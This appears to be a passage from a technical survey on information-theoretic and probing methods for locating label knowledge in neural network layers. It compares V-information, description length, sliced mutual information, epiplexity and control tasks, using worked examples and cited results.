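Kleinman and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten numbered classes. The network only had to predict whether an image's class number was odd or even, which is an arbitrary division. Early in training, its last layer nevertheless gained usable information about all ten classes. Around the hundredth pass through the training images, this information fell to 1 bit, the amount provided by the odd-or-even answer.

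This looks like the compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described, now measured with a method that works on a large network. But the fall did not occur with batches of more than 128 images or with a low initial learning rate of 0.01, and a ResNet-18 trained on a similar dataset with 100 classes showed no clear rise and fall. It is therefore doubtful that the pattern is a general feature of learning. The result does show that the usable information in a layer depends on the choice of labels, since a score for odd versus even would have shown neither the rise nor the fall.

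### When a middle layer beats the last

Recent measurements on vision transformers show that usable information does not always increase with depth. If it did, it would always be highest in the last layer and be of little help in locating anything. The question first arose with language models, where *Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) found that some middle layer beat the last one on nearly every task. On images, the paper found the same effect only in a model trained to predict an image piece by piece, and concluded that this type of training was responsible.

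Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, offer a different explanation. They note that the earlier vision tests used only ImageNet, which was part of the models' training data. They fitted linear probes to the layers of a vision transformer with 86 million weights, which had been trained on a larger version of ImageNet, using 11 other image datasets. On datasets that resembled the training images, such as photographs of flowers, the last layers did well. On images with added noise, middle layers were better. When they trained the whole network further on each new dataset, the best layer was again at the end.

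Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, found similar effects when the test images differed from the training images in noise, colour or the mix of groups shown. They fitted probes on images of the new kind and compared the best middle layer with the last layer before the output. For ResNets, the middle layer was ahead by 1.6 to 16.8 percentage points on four datasets. For vision transformers, the differences on three datasets were +1.1, +1.3 and −0.2 points, so the advantage is not universal.

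In the largest study of the question, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted nearly 90,000 linear probes to 15 vision transformers on 18 datasets. They probed eight places in every layer, including the layer's final output and several points inside its attention and MLP blocks. The next table shows four results for models with 307 million weights. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without class labels, whereas ViT learned from labelled ones.

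| Model and dataset | Accuracy at the last layer's output | Gain at the best place |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 1.2 points |
| ViT, sketches | 45.1% | 7.3 points |
| DINOv2, quick drawings | 59.6% | 8.4 points |
| DINOv3, pets | 94.8% | 0.0 points |

The gain was larger on datasets that were harder for the models, with a rank correlation of 0.87. As Odonnat and colleagues added more noise or blur to CIFAR-10 images, the gain grew and the best place moved towards earlier layers. They chose the best place after seeing the test results, so the gains are upper limits on what choosing in advance could achieve.

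The best probe often read from inside a layer. An MLP block expands each token into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and then shrinks the list with a linear map. The best probe read the long list just after the nonlinear function in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, and a layer's final output in only 5.9%. The linear map that shrinks the list cannot add anything for a linear observer, but the longer list also gives the probe more weights, which may account for some of its advantage.

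The smaller study by Odonnat and Feofanov's team shows why small differences between components should be interpreted cautiously. On CIFAR-10, the best probe accuracy was 85.3% on the long lists and 90.0% after the linear map. But an ideal linear observer of the long list could apply the map itself and do at least as well as any linear observer of the shorter one. The difference must therefore come from how the researchers fitted the probes or from having too few images, not from the usable information in the network.

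Some capabilities also peak at different layers of the same network. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a large vision model to match images and videos with their captions. They found strong features for reading text, estimating depth and tracking objects in its middle layers, and the best layer differed for each task. Further training could move these features to the end of the network.

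These studies mostly concern labels that the networks were not trained to predict. When a classifier is tested on its own classes and familiar images, linear probe accuracy usually rises through to the last layer. A peak in a middle layer is a sign that later layers have made some distinctions harder to read in favour of those that training rewarded. Mutual information could only fall in such a case, and for an accurate classifier's own labels it could hardly fall at all.

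### What a component adds to another

Comparing the scores of two components can still mislead when they carry different parts of the label. In the exclusive-or network, the OR and AND units each score 0.31 bits. The difference of zero suggests that AND adds nothing to OR, although the two together determine the label.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by letting the observer see the baseline in both cases. If B is the baseline and C the component, then

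I_V(C→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,C)

To estimate what a component adds to a baseline, a researcher fits one probe to the baseline followed by a row of zeros and another to the baseline followed by the component's activations, then subtracts the second probe's loss from the first's. With OR as the baseline, the first loss is 0.69 bits and the second approaches 0, so AND adds 0.69 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo, a language model with one layer of fixed word embeddings and two layers that use context. Subtracting the embedding's score from each contextual layer's score gave 0.20 bits about a word's part of speech for the first and 0.16 for the second. The conditional measure gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline was therefore in information that the embedding already supplied. The same method could test whether the last layers of a vision transformer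 add anything on unfamiliar images, even where they score below a middle layer. With the middle layer as the baseline, the measure would count what the last layers add without subtracting what they lack.

The most natural baseline for locating object knowledge is the image itself. For a logistic observer, the two pixels carry 0 bits about the label and the AND unit carries 0.31. Given all three numbers, the observer can read the label from a weighted sum, as the output unit of the skip-connection network does, so the AND unit adds a full bit to the pixels. Shannon's conditional information would be 0 bits here. The same holds for any component that a network without randomness computes from the image, because the pixels already determine its activations.

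## Other measures for limited observers

V-information restricts the rules an observer may use, but it assumes that the observer has seen enough labelled examples to find the best of those rules. Other measures instead limit the number of examples, the observer's view of the activations, or the computing time. To locate object knowledge, a measure must be able to give a layer a higher score than the pixels. It is misleading if the score can rise without the label becoming easier to read.

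### Learning from few examples

Pimentel and colleagues argued that BERT's embeddings contain exactly as much information about syntax as the original sentence. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, trace this result to the assumption that the observer knows the true probabilities. Their observer has to learn them. It starts with a prior, which says how plausible each possible prediction rule is, and updates this after seeing N labelled examples. The Bayesian mutual information of a component T is then

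I_N(T→Y) = H_N(Y) − H_N(Y|T)

where H_N(Y) is the observer's average loss on new cases when it predicts the label without any input, and H_N(Y|T) is its average loss when it sees T. Under some technical conditions, the difference approaches Shannon's mutual information as N grows, provided that the true probabilities are among the rules the observer considers possible. Otherwise it approaches V-information.

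In the two-pixel example, suppose the observer knows that each image always has the same label, but considers both labels equally likely until it sees the image with its label. It loses 1 bit on a new image and nothing on one it has seen. After N random examples, a given image is still new with probability (3/4)^N, so the pixels carry 1 − (3/4)^N bits for this observer. The observer learns faster from the hidden layer than from the pixels because the hidden layer has only three values, one of which occurs half the time.

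The last column of the table adds a copy of the network's output that is randomly wrong 10% of the time. Because the observer already knows how reliable the copy is, it gets 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits without any examples, but it can never get more.

| Labelled examples | Two pixels (bits) | Hidden layer (bits) | Unreliable copy of the output (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
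| 2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.53 |

The hidden layer scores higher than the pixels when the observer has seen one or more examples, even though this observer can learn any rule that assigns labels to the four images. Limiting the data is therefore enough to distinguish the layer from the pixels. The gap closes as the number of examples, N, grows, because an observer with unlimited examples and no restriction on its rules gets the full bit from either.

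Bayesian mutual information can also be negative. V-information rules this out by allowing the observer to ignore its input, but an observer that is still being trained may not have learned what to ignore. Pimentel and Cotterell found negative values when they trained probes on a handful of examples to predict the grammatical relation between two words. The embeddings of BERT and similar models made the predictions worse than no input, while the simpler fastText embeddings already helped.

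### Rankings that change with the amount of data

In the table, the unreliable copy ranks above the pixels with two examples and below them with three. The copy is easy to use but contains errors that no amount of data can remove. The pixels contain the whole label, but the observer has to learn how to read it.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, give a larger version of this example, in which the label depends on whether an unknown subset of d pixels contains an odd number of white ones. They recommend plotting a probe's loss on new cases against the number of training examples. An ordinary probe result is one point on this curve. Mutual information corresponds to the level the curve approaches with unlimited data, if the probe is flexible enough.

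They found real reversals with probes for handwritten digits. One probe received the pixels. Another received the output of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct them. The third received the last hidden layer of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs instead of digits. The losses are in nats.

| Input to the probe | Loss after 60 examples | Loss after 31,936 examples |
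|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 |

With 60 examples, the autoencoder's output looks best and the pixels look worst. With 31,936, the layer from the network trained on photographs looks best, followed by the pixels and then the autoencoder's output. That layer beats the pixels at both sample sizes, even though its network never saw a digit during training.

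### The cost of sending the labels

Description length summarizes the whole learning process in one number. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine a sender who has a list of activations with their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

In the online code, the sender transmits a small first batch of labels uncompressed, at log₂ C bits each for C classes. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that batch. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next batch, so a label to which the probe gives probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits. Both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The total code length is approximately the area under the loss-data curve.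 A representation gets a short code if the probe learns quickly from it and reaches a low loss.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which directly includes the probe's description in the code length. The sender transmits the probe's weights, using fewer digits where an exact value doesn't matter, and then the labels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the two codes as the standard ways of computing code lengths for deep networks.

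Description length detects differences that accuracy can miss or even reverse. Voita and Titov trained probes on ELMo's fixed word embeddings to predict either parts of speech or random tags, with one tag assigned to each word in the vocabulary. The probes were right 93.7% of the time on parts of speech and 96.3% on random tags, which would suggest that the embeddings represent random tags better than grammar. But the online code needed 173,000 bits for parts of speech and 302,000 for random tags, because a probe has to learn random tags word by word, whereas words with similar embeddings tend to share a part of speech. The variational code gave similar results, at 163,000 and 267,000 bits.

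However, description length also depends on the number of examples, and its ranking can reverse later than that of the loss. In the two-pixel example, the observer needs 1 bit the first time it meets each image, so the total for the pixels approaches 4 bits. With the unreliable copy, every label takes 0.47 bits. The pixels give a lower loss after three examples, but the copy has the shorter code for up to seven labels because the pixels' total still includes the bits for the first few labels. In the digit experiment, the pixels gave a lower loss than the autoencoder after 31,936 examples, but their description length was still slightly greater, at 5,002 nats to 4,898.

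The ranking of layers within a single network can also change with the amount of labelled data. When Whitney and colleagues measured ELMo's three layers with 461 labelled words, the fixed embeddings had the shortest code for parts of speech. With 474,838 words, the first contextual layer had the shortest code, at 52,649 nats compared with 92,403 for the embeddings.

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the loss to be reached instead of the number of examples. Their ε sample complexity is the number of examples a probe needs before its expected loss falls to a chosen tolerance ε. Their surplus description length adds up only the part of the loss above ε. For handwritten digits with a tolerance of 0.1 nats, a probe on the network trained on photographs needed 3,395 examples, and a probe on the pixels needed 31,936. A probe on the autoencoder had still not reached the tolerance with 31,936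 examples, so its ε sample complexity is known only to be higher.

This removes the dependence on the size of the dataset, but the result now depends on the tolerance. In the two-pixel example, with a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the unreliable copy needs no examples and the pixels need three, so the measure favours the copy. At 0.1 bits, the pixels need nine and the copy never reaches the tolerance. An engineer can justify a tolerance more easily than an arbitrary dataset size, since a particular use often requires a particular accuracy. It is less clear what tolerance would be right for deciding where object knowledge resides.

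All these measures can also change when the activations are altered in ways that leave the same prediction rules available. Pimentel and Cotterell's prior treats large probe weights as unlikely. Multiplying every activation by 100 lets the probe make the same predictions with weights 100 times smaller, so it may learn faster from a few examples. Adding exact copies of an activation has a similar effect, because the probe can spread a large weight over the copies. Rescaling all activations to the same variance before fitting the probes would remove the effect of multiplication but not that of copying. Both effects fade as the number of examples grows.

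### One random view at a time

Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, let the observer see only a single weighted sum of the component's activations. The weights form a vector of length 1 whose direction is chosen at random, with every direction equally likely. The observer knows the weights and may use any rule to predict the label from the sum. Sliced mutual information is the mutual information between the sum and the label, averaged over all directions. If the target is also a list of numbers, the measure also replaces it with its own random weighted sum.

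The main advantage of sliced mutual information is that estimating it takes far fewer samples. For a component with d activations, the error of ordinary estimators of mutual information shrinks only as n^(−1/d) for large d, where n is the number of samples. With d = 10, halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many samples. The error of the sliced estimate shrinks approximately as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many samples and four times as many random directions.

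Goldfeld and Greenewald use a simple example to show how processing can raise the measure. A component has two activations, X₁ and X₂, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The observer has to predict X₁, so X₂ is irrelevant. Now multiply X₂ by a number a between 0 and 1. With weights w₁ and w₂, the observer sees w₁X₁ + a·w₂X₂, where the first term is the signal and the second is noise. This sum carries

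½ log₂(1 + w₁²/(a²w₂²))

bits about X₁. If the two weights are equal, that is 0.5 bits for a = 1, 1.66 for a = 1/3 and 2.82 for a = 1/7. Averaging over all directions gives a simple result:

sliced mutual information = log₂(1 + 1/a)

It rises from 1 bit at a = 1 to 2 bits at a = 1/3 and 3 bits at a = 1/7. The ordinary mutual information is infinite for every a, because the component contains every digit of X₁. Lowering a makes the target easier to read only for an observer who has to accept random weights, since one who can choose them can set w₂ to zero, which works equally well for every a.

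Goldfeld and Greenewald consider this useful because a network that maximizes sliced information would learn to suppress irrelevant features. They tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits, either two 0s or two 1s, so the two images shared at most 1 bit of information. The estimated sliced information between the images was 0.075 bits after a random linear map and 0.680 bits after a learned map.

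For any finite collection of images, however, the exact sliced mutual information with the label cannot be higher for a layer than for the pixels. A random weighted sum, like the arbitrary unit with weights 0.3 and 0.8, almost always keeps a finite set of inputs apart, so it loses no label information. The sliced and ordinary label information are therefore equal, and the data processing inequality applies again. In the two-pixel example, both the pixels and the hidden layer have exactly 1 bit of sliced information about the label. A layer can score higher than the pixels only if one treats the images as continuous, adds noise, or uses an estimator that ignores small differences.

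### Width and repetition

*Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) argues that sliced mutual information is also misleading for continuous variables. It considers two lists of d normally distributed numbers, where each number has correlation ρ with its counterpart and is independent of all the others. The ordinary mutual information is −(d/2) log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, which grows in proportion to d. The sliced version falls toward zero as d increases, because random weighted sums of two long lists usually have very little in common.

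Sliced mutual information also levels off long before the lists match. As ρ approaches 1 and the lists become identical, ordinary mutual information grows without limit, but the sliced value never exceeds 3/(d − 1) nats.

The problem also arises when one side is a single variable, such as a class label. The sliced information between a list and its own first number equals the exact limit for two identical lists. The same limit therefore applies to a component in which one activation equals the target and the others are unrelated noise of the same variance.

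| Activations in the component | Sliced information about one of them (bits) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.085 |
| 256 | 0.0028 |
| 2,048 | 0.00035 |

If each layer of ResNet-50 had one activation from which a linear observer could read the target perfectly, the sliced score would still fall to an eighth of its initial value. The fall would be due purely to width, because the number of channels grows from 256 after the first block to 2,048 at the end.

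Repetition has the opposite effect. If each list has ten numbers and the correlation is 0.9, the ordinary mutual information is 12 bits and the sliced information is below 0.085 bits. Replacing each list with ten copies of its first number cuts the mutual information to 1.2 bits but raises the sliced information to 1.2 bits, because every random sum now depends on the same number. When Semenenko and colleagues trained a network to maximize sliced information about handwritten digits, its two outputs quickly became redundant. Goldfeld and Greenewald had hoped that the measure would find informative features, but it can reward repeating one feature at the expense of the others.

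Their exact formulas apply only to normal distributions, and they ran their saturation tests on synthetic data without the structure of images. Even so, we can't use a rise or fall in sliced information between layers of different width to judge whether the label became easier to read. Comparing each layer with an untrained copy of the same width would remove the direct effect of width, but training could still change how often the layer repeats the same information, so a higher score may just reflect more repetition, even between layers of equal width.

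### Limited computing time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the observer's computing time. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that such an observer can extract from data. For a given time limit, consider all the programs that can compute the probability of a dataset before time runs out. The best program P is the one that minimizes

(length of P in bits) + (average of log₂(1/P(data)))

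The first term is the epiplexity of the data, and the second is their time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable. A sequence that repeats 01 has little of either, because a very short program predicts it. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no fast program can predict it better than chance. Epiplexity is high only if the data contain a lot of regularity and the observer has time to find it.

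A deterministic computation can raise epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues took random rows of 64 black or white cells and updated them 48 times with a fixed rule that set each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With one rule, the models learned almost immediately, so there was little to extract. With a second, they never improved. With a third, they kept improving with longer training, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

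The simplest estimate comes from the model's loss during training, when it predicts each new example before learning from it. The final model's loss on each example is subtracted from the loss at the time, and the differences are added up to give the area between the loss curve and the final loss. The reasoning is that the losses during training add up to the bits needed to encode both the examples and the trained model, and subtracting the final model's losses removes the bits for the examples. Finzi and colleagues warn that this is not rigorous, since the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound, and the implied program may not run within the time limit. They also give a stricter method, in which one model learns from data generated by another. It typically takes 2 to 10 times as long and gives estimates several times smaller, though it ranked their datasets similarly.

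Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract from data, and Finzi and colleagues propose it mainly as a guide for choosing training data. Using it to compare a classifier's layers would extend their proposal. The natural starting point is their conditional version, which measures the size of the program needed to predict a label from an image. With a layer's activations in place of the image, it would measure how much structure is left to learn.

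A lower score would then be better. Take again the observer that has a loss of 1 bit the first time it sees each value. The area under its loss curve is 4 bits for the two pixels, 3 for the hidden layer and 2 for a reliable output, because these components have four, three and two possible values. If a high score were a sign of knowledge, the pixels would rank highest. Finzi and colleagues also found that a harder task led to a higher score in chess. Models that had to predict the moves from the final board, which is harder than predicting the board from the moves, extracted more structure from the same games. Making a label harder to read can therefore raise epiplexity, as long as the observer can still learn to read it.

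A low epiplexity is also ambiguous, because the label may be easy to read from the layer or missing from it. A single pixel of the two-pixel image, for example, has an epiplexity of about zero because there is nothing to learn from it. A comparison of layers would therefore also need the time-bounded entropy, to distinguish the two cases. Every layer would need the same number of examples and the same amount of computation, and the learner would have to be tuned separately for each, since a badly tuned learner makes any layer look worse.

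Finally, the comparison depends on whether computing the layer counts towards the time limit. If it doesn't, an observer who reads a late layer gets the results of all the earlier computation without using any of its own time. Suppose instead that the observer who starts from the pixels gets enough extra time to run the network up to that layer. Its program can then include that part of the network, so the sum of epiplexity and entropy for the pixels can exceed the sum for the layer by at most the number of bits needed to write down that part, including its weights, plus a small constant.

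## Whether the choice of observer makes the location arbitrary

The logistic observer extracted no information from the two pixels and the full bit from the hidden layer, but the network does not determine which observer to use. Choosing a different one can change where the knowledge appears to be, or leave it with no apparent location.

Suppose an image has three independent black-or-white pixels, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and its label is 1 if an odd number of them are white. A network computes the label in two steps. Step A replaces X₁ and X₂ with their exclusive-or and leaves X₃ unchanged. Step B takes the exclusive-or of that result and X₃. The table gives the usable information in bits, in the limit of large weights, for three observers. Each forms a total and turns it into a probability, as the logistic observer does, but they differ in which terms the total may include.

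| What the observer may use | Pixels | After step A | After step B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Also products of two activations | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Also products of three activations | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The zeros follow from the same argument as before. Any single pixel, or product of two pixels, has the same average over the images with label 1 as over those with label 0. The average total is therefore the same for both labels, and the observer can do no better than answer 50%.

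The network is the same in every row, but an observer limited to weighted sums would attribute all the object knowledge to step B. One who can multiply two numbers would attribute it to step A, and one who can multiply three would attribute it to neither.

### When a layer cannot help

The last row of the table is an instance of a general rule. Let a layer compute T₂ = g(T₁), and let f be any rule in the family V for reading T₂. Someone who has only T₁ can apply g first and then f. Suppose that this longer rule is also in V, whatever f is, and that the family allows the same predictions without an input at both layers. The longer rule makes the same prediction from T₁ as f makes from T₂, so its average loss is the same. The lowest loss from T₁ is therefore no higher than the loss of any rule for T₂:

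H_V(Y|T₁) ≤ H_V(Y|T₂)

Subtracting both sides from H_V(Y) gives

I_V(T₂→Y) ≤ I_V(T₁→Y)

A layer cannot raise V-information if applying the layer and then any rule in V is itself a rule in V. The data processing inequality is the special case in which V contains every rule.

In the two-pixel example, let the observer multiply the pixels and use the total

s = 2k·X₁ + 2k·X₂ − 4k·X₁X₂ − k

This is k when the label is 1 and −k when it is 0, as it was for the logistic observer at the hidden layer, so the pixels now also give the full bit in the limit. The observer itself computes the product X₁X₂, which is the output of the AND unit, so the hidden layer gives it no more information about the label.

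A limit on computing time does not prevent this unless the limit is tight. Xu and colleagues consider, for example, an observer who can use any rule that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. An ordinary classifier runs in polynomial time, and so does a classifier followed by another polynomial-time rule, so none of the classifier's layers raises the usable information for this observer.

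Xu and colleagues also prove that enlarging the family of rules available to an observer never raises its lowest loss. If H_V(Y) equals H(Y), a component's score therefore cannot fall as the observer gains rules, and it cannot exceed the component's mutual information with the label. That limit is nearly the same for every full layer of an accurate classifier. With a strong enough observer, the layers' scores are therefore nearly equal, which is why mutual information was useless for locating anything.

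### The rest of the network as the observer

One could try to avoid an arbitrary choice by taking the observer from the network itself. All the layers after a given layer already take its activations as input, directly or indirectly. The observer at that layer would be exactly those later layers, with their trained weights, plus the option of ignoring the input.

At the last hidden layer, this observer applies the output layer. Five layers earlier it applies those five layers and then the output layer, and at the pixels it runs the whole network. In every case it arrives at the probabilities that the network itself gives. If L is the network's average loss, then the usable information is

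H(Y) − L

at every full layer and at the pixels, provided that L is below H(Y). If L is higher, the observer ignores its input and the score is zero everywhere. With 1,000 equally common classes and an average loss of 0.50 bits, the score is 9.97 − 0.50 = 9.47 bits at every depth.

The profile is exactly flat even though this observer can use its input in only one way at each layer, and the network determines that way.

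If observers can retrain the weights of the remaining layers but not change their design, an observer at one layer can match the observer at the next by keeping the original weights of the layer between them. By the argument above, usable information then cannot increase with depth, so the pixels contain at least as much of it as any layer.

A linear probe gives a rising profile because the probe stays the same size while the network before it grows. A probe on the tenth layer applies its weighted sum after ten layers of computation on the pixels, while a probe on the second layer does so after only two. V-information can locate knowledge only if the observer does not shrink as the network before it grows. The simplest way to ensure this is to use the same observer at every depth, but the choice of that observer then needs a justification.

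### Why a weighted sum

An engineer who plans to attach a linear classifier to some layer has an obvious reason to choose a linear probe as the observer, because the probe is what they intend to use. Someone who asks where the knowledge resides has no such use in mind, so they need a better reason for choosing that observer.

One possible reason to choose a linear probe as the observer is the classifier's own design. Its last layer usually computes a weighted sum for each class and turns the sums into probabilities, so a linear probe tests whether the network could have stopped at an earlier layer and applied the same kind of final step. This argument is good at the last hidden layer but weaker further back, where the activations go to another nonlinear layer and nothing in training rewards a format that a linear classifier could read. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020)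 reports this as an objection to relying only on simple probes.

The argument extends to the middle of a network, where many units also start by taking a weighted sum. A single unit in the next layer could in principle compute the same weighted sum as a linear probe. But in a convolutional network that unit receives only a small patch of the layer, while a probe may combine activations from the whole image. The probe also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that any unit has them.

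DiCarlo and Cox (2007) make a similar argument about the brain in *Untangling invariant object recognition*. They treat each glimpse of an object as a point in a space with about a million axes, one for each cell that sends signals out of the retina. As a face turns, moves or changes size, the point travels over a curved surface. Two faces produce two surfaces that do not cross but are crumpled together like two sheets of paper, so no flat boundary separates them. The retina has the information needed to distinguish the faces, but in a bad format. DiCarlo and Cox argue that later stages of the visual system flatten the surfaces until a flat boundary can separate them. They prefer linear classifiers because each one is a thresholded weighted sum, which a single neuron can compute in one step.

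The main evidence comes from Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*. They recorded from more than 300 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's object pathway, while two monkeys looked at 77 greyscale objects in eight categories, such as human faces, vehicles and food. They trained linear classifiers to predict the object or its category from the number of electrical pulses at each site.

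| Recording sites | Correct category (chance 12.5%) | Correct object (chance 1.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 49% |
| 256 | 94% | 72% |

A classifier trained on objects at one size and position lost less than 10% of its performance when the objects were shifted or scaled. Hung and colleagues also tried more complex classifiers, which did no better than linear ones when reading more than 64 sites. Within the range they tried, then, the result at this stage hardly depends on the choice of observer.

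The comparison with earlier stages is weaker. DiCarlo and Cox report that the same classifiers fail on an equally large population from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but that population was simulated. V1 also has about 100 times as many neurons as the retina has output cells, so a few hundred of them are a very small sample and may miss parts of the object. The pictures also weren't matched for brightness or contrast, and Hung and colleagues state in their supplement that such simple properties partly reveal an object's category.

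Hung and colleagues caution that the brain need not decode the cells as their classifiers did. DiCarlo and Cox note that object recognition can be described either as a very complex decision applied to the retina's signals or as a series of new representations followed by a simple decision. They concede that the difference is "largely terminology" from a computational point of view, but prefer the second description because it divides the problem along the actual stages of the visual system. That is a good reason for a research programme to use linear readout, but it does not make linear readout the correct test of where knowledge is.

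### Information that is cheap to reach

A more general defence comes from the philosophy of mind. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, proposed that information is explicit if a system can access it in constant time, which roughly means the time does not grow with the amount the system has to process. By this standard, a phone number on a label is explicit, but one that can be found only by searching a directory is not, because a longer directory takes longer to search.

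Psychologists more often call knowledge explicit if a person can put it into words. Kirsh (2009), in *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit*, calls this restriction to language needlessly confining, and it would be useless for a classifier that outputs only class scores. A criterion based on how much work it takes to access the knowledge applies to both people and machines. It also explains why the pixels should not get credit for the label, since someone would still have to do all the work of recognition.

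Taken literally, though, constant time is the wrong standard for a classifier. A feedforward network performs the same number of operations on every image of a given size, so it gets from the pixels to a label in constant time, and by that standard the pixels would represent the label explicitly. For ordinary language, the standard is too strict. Longer sentences take longer to understand, so hardly any sentence would state its content explicitly.

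A graded version avoids both results by treating information as more explicit the less work it takes to extract. This version needs a definition of work. A weighted sum of 2,048 activations takes one step for a unit that receives them all at once, but 2,048 multiplications for a processor that handles them one at a time. On hardware with a fast exclusive-or circuit, the label of the two-pixel image is one step away from the pixels. The amount of work gives a principled reason to prefer simple observers, but how those observers rank still depends on the machine.

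It does suggest fixing an acceptable loss and finding the least powerful observer that reaches it at each layer, instead of fixing the observer and measuring the loss. In the three-pixel example, for any acceptable loss below 1 bit, the observer must be able to multiply three activations at the pixels and two after step A, while a weighted sum is enough after step B. The requirement falls by one at each step, so both steps get some of the credit.

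### Width and chance

Even if everyone agreed to use linear probes, the observer would still vary across layers. On ResNet-50, a linear probe that takes each channel's average as input and distinguishes 1,000 classes has 257,000 adjustable weights after the first block and about 2.05 million after the last.

A probe on a wider layer needs more images, but the width can also make a label easier to read, even if the layer is untrained. Suppose a layer of ReLU units without biases receives the two pixels, with every weight drawn at random from the same distribution, centred on zero. A unit with a positive weight on X₁ and a larger negative weight on X₂ is active only for the image (1, 0). On average, one unit in eight is like this, and another one in eight is active only for (0, 1). A layer with at least one of each lets a linear observer recover the whole bit, because the sum of the two units'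 outputs is positive exactly when the label is 1.

With ten random units, the chance of this is 53%, and with 40 it is 99%. The random layer would then score as high as the trained OR and AND units.

An untrained copy of the network would reveal a rise of this kind. Researchers can also equalize the probes by reducing every layer to the same number of activations, or by limiting the rank of the probe's weight matrix, which is the number of independent weighted sums the probe can use. Either method may discard more information about the label at one layer than at another, so it is safer to report the results with and without it.

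### Random labels as a control

A probe may also memorize what it appears to find. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by assigning a random tag to each word in the vocabulary, as Voita and Titov later did. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random tags.

On the first contextual layer of ELMo, a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random tags with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by switching off random units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

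The choice between accuracy and selectivity can reverse the ranking of layers, as these results for linear probes show.

| Layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained contextual layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second contextual layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first layer is the better place to look for parts of speech if we judge probes by accuracy, but the second is better if we judge them by selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognizing the individual word, which is still easy there.

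*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI systems, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. The table doesn't quite support this. The second layer has higher selectivity only because its accuracy on random tags is 6.0 points lower, and its accuracy on real tags is also 0.6 points lower. The layer may have lost the words' identities without representing grammar any better.

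*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with a method that probes a language model through prompts. The method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. A random tag depends on the word, and the representation may well make the word easy to identify. Selectivity therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so it does not correct for the probe's power alone.

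Control tasks also need some adapting for images. Words recur, but a photograph usually appears only once, so if every photograph had its own random label, a probe would score at chance on new ones at every layer. The random labels must be assigned to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, applies this principle. Success in its task depended partly on a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control gives every position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

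A suitable control for a probe that separates animals from other objects would divide the same classes into two random groups. A probe that only recognizes each class and memorizes its group would do about equally well on both tasks. Hung and colleagues made such a comparison with their monkeys, and categorization became substantially worse when they replaced the eight categories with random groups of objects. If the suspected shortcut is the background, the control should assign random labels to backgrounds rather than classes.

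### Many observers at once

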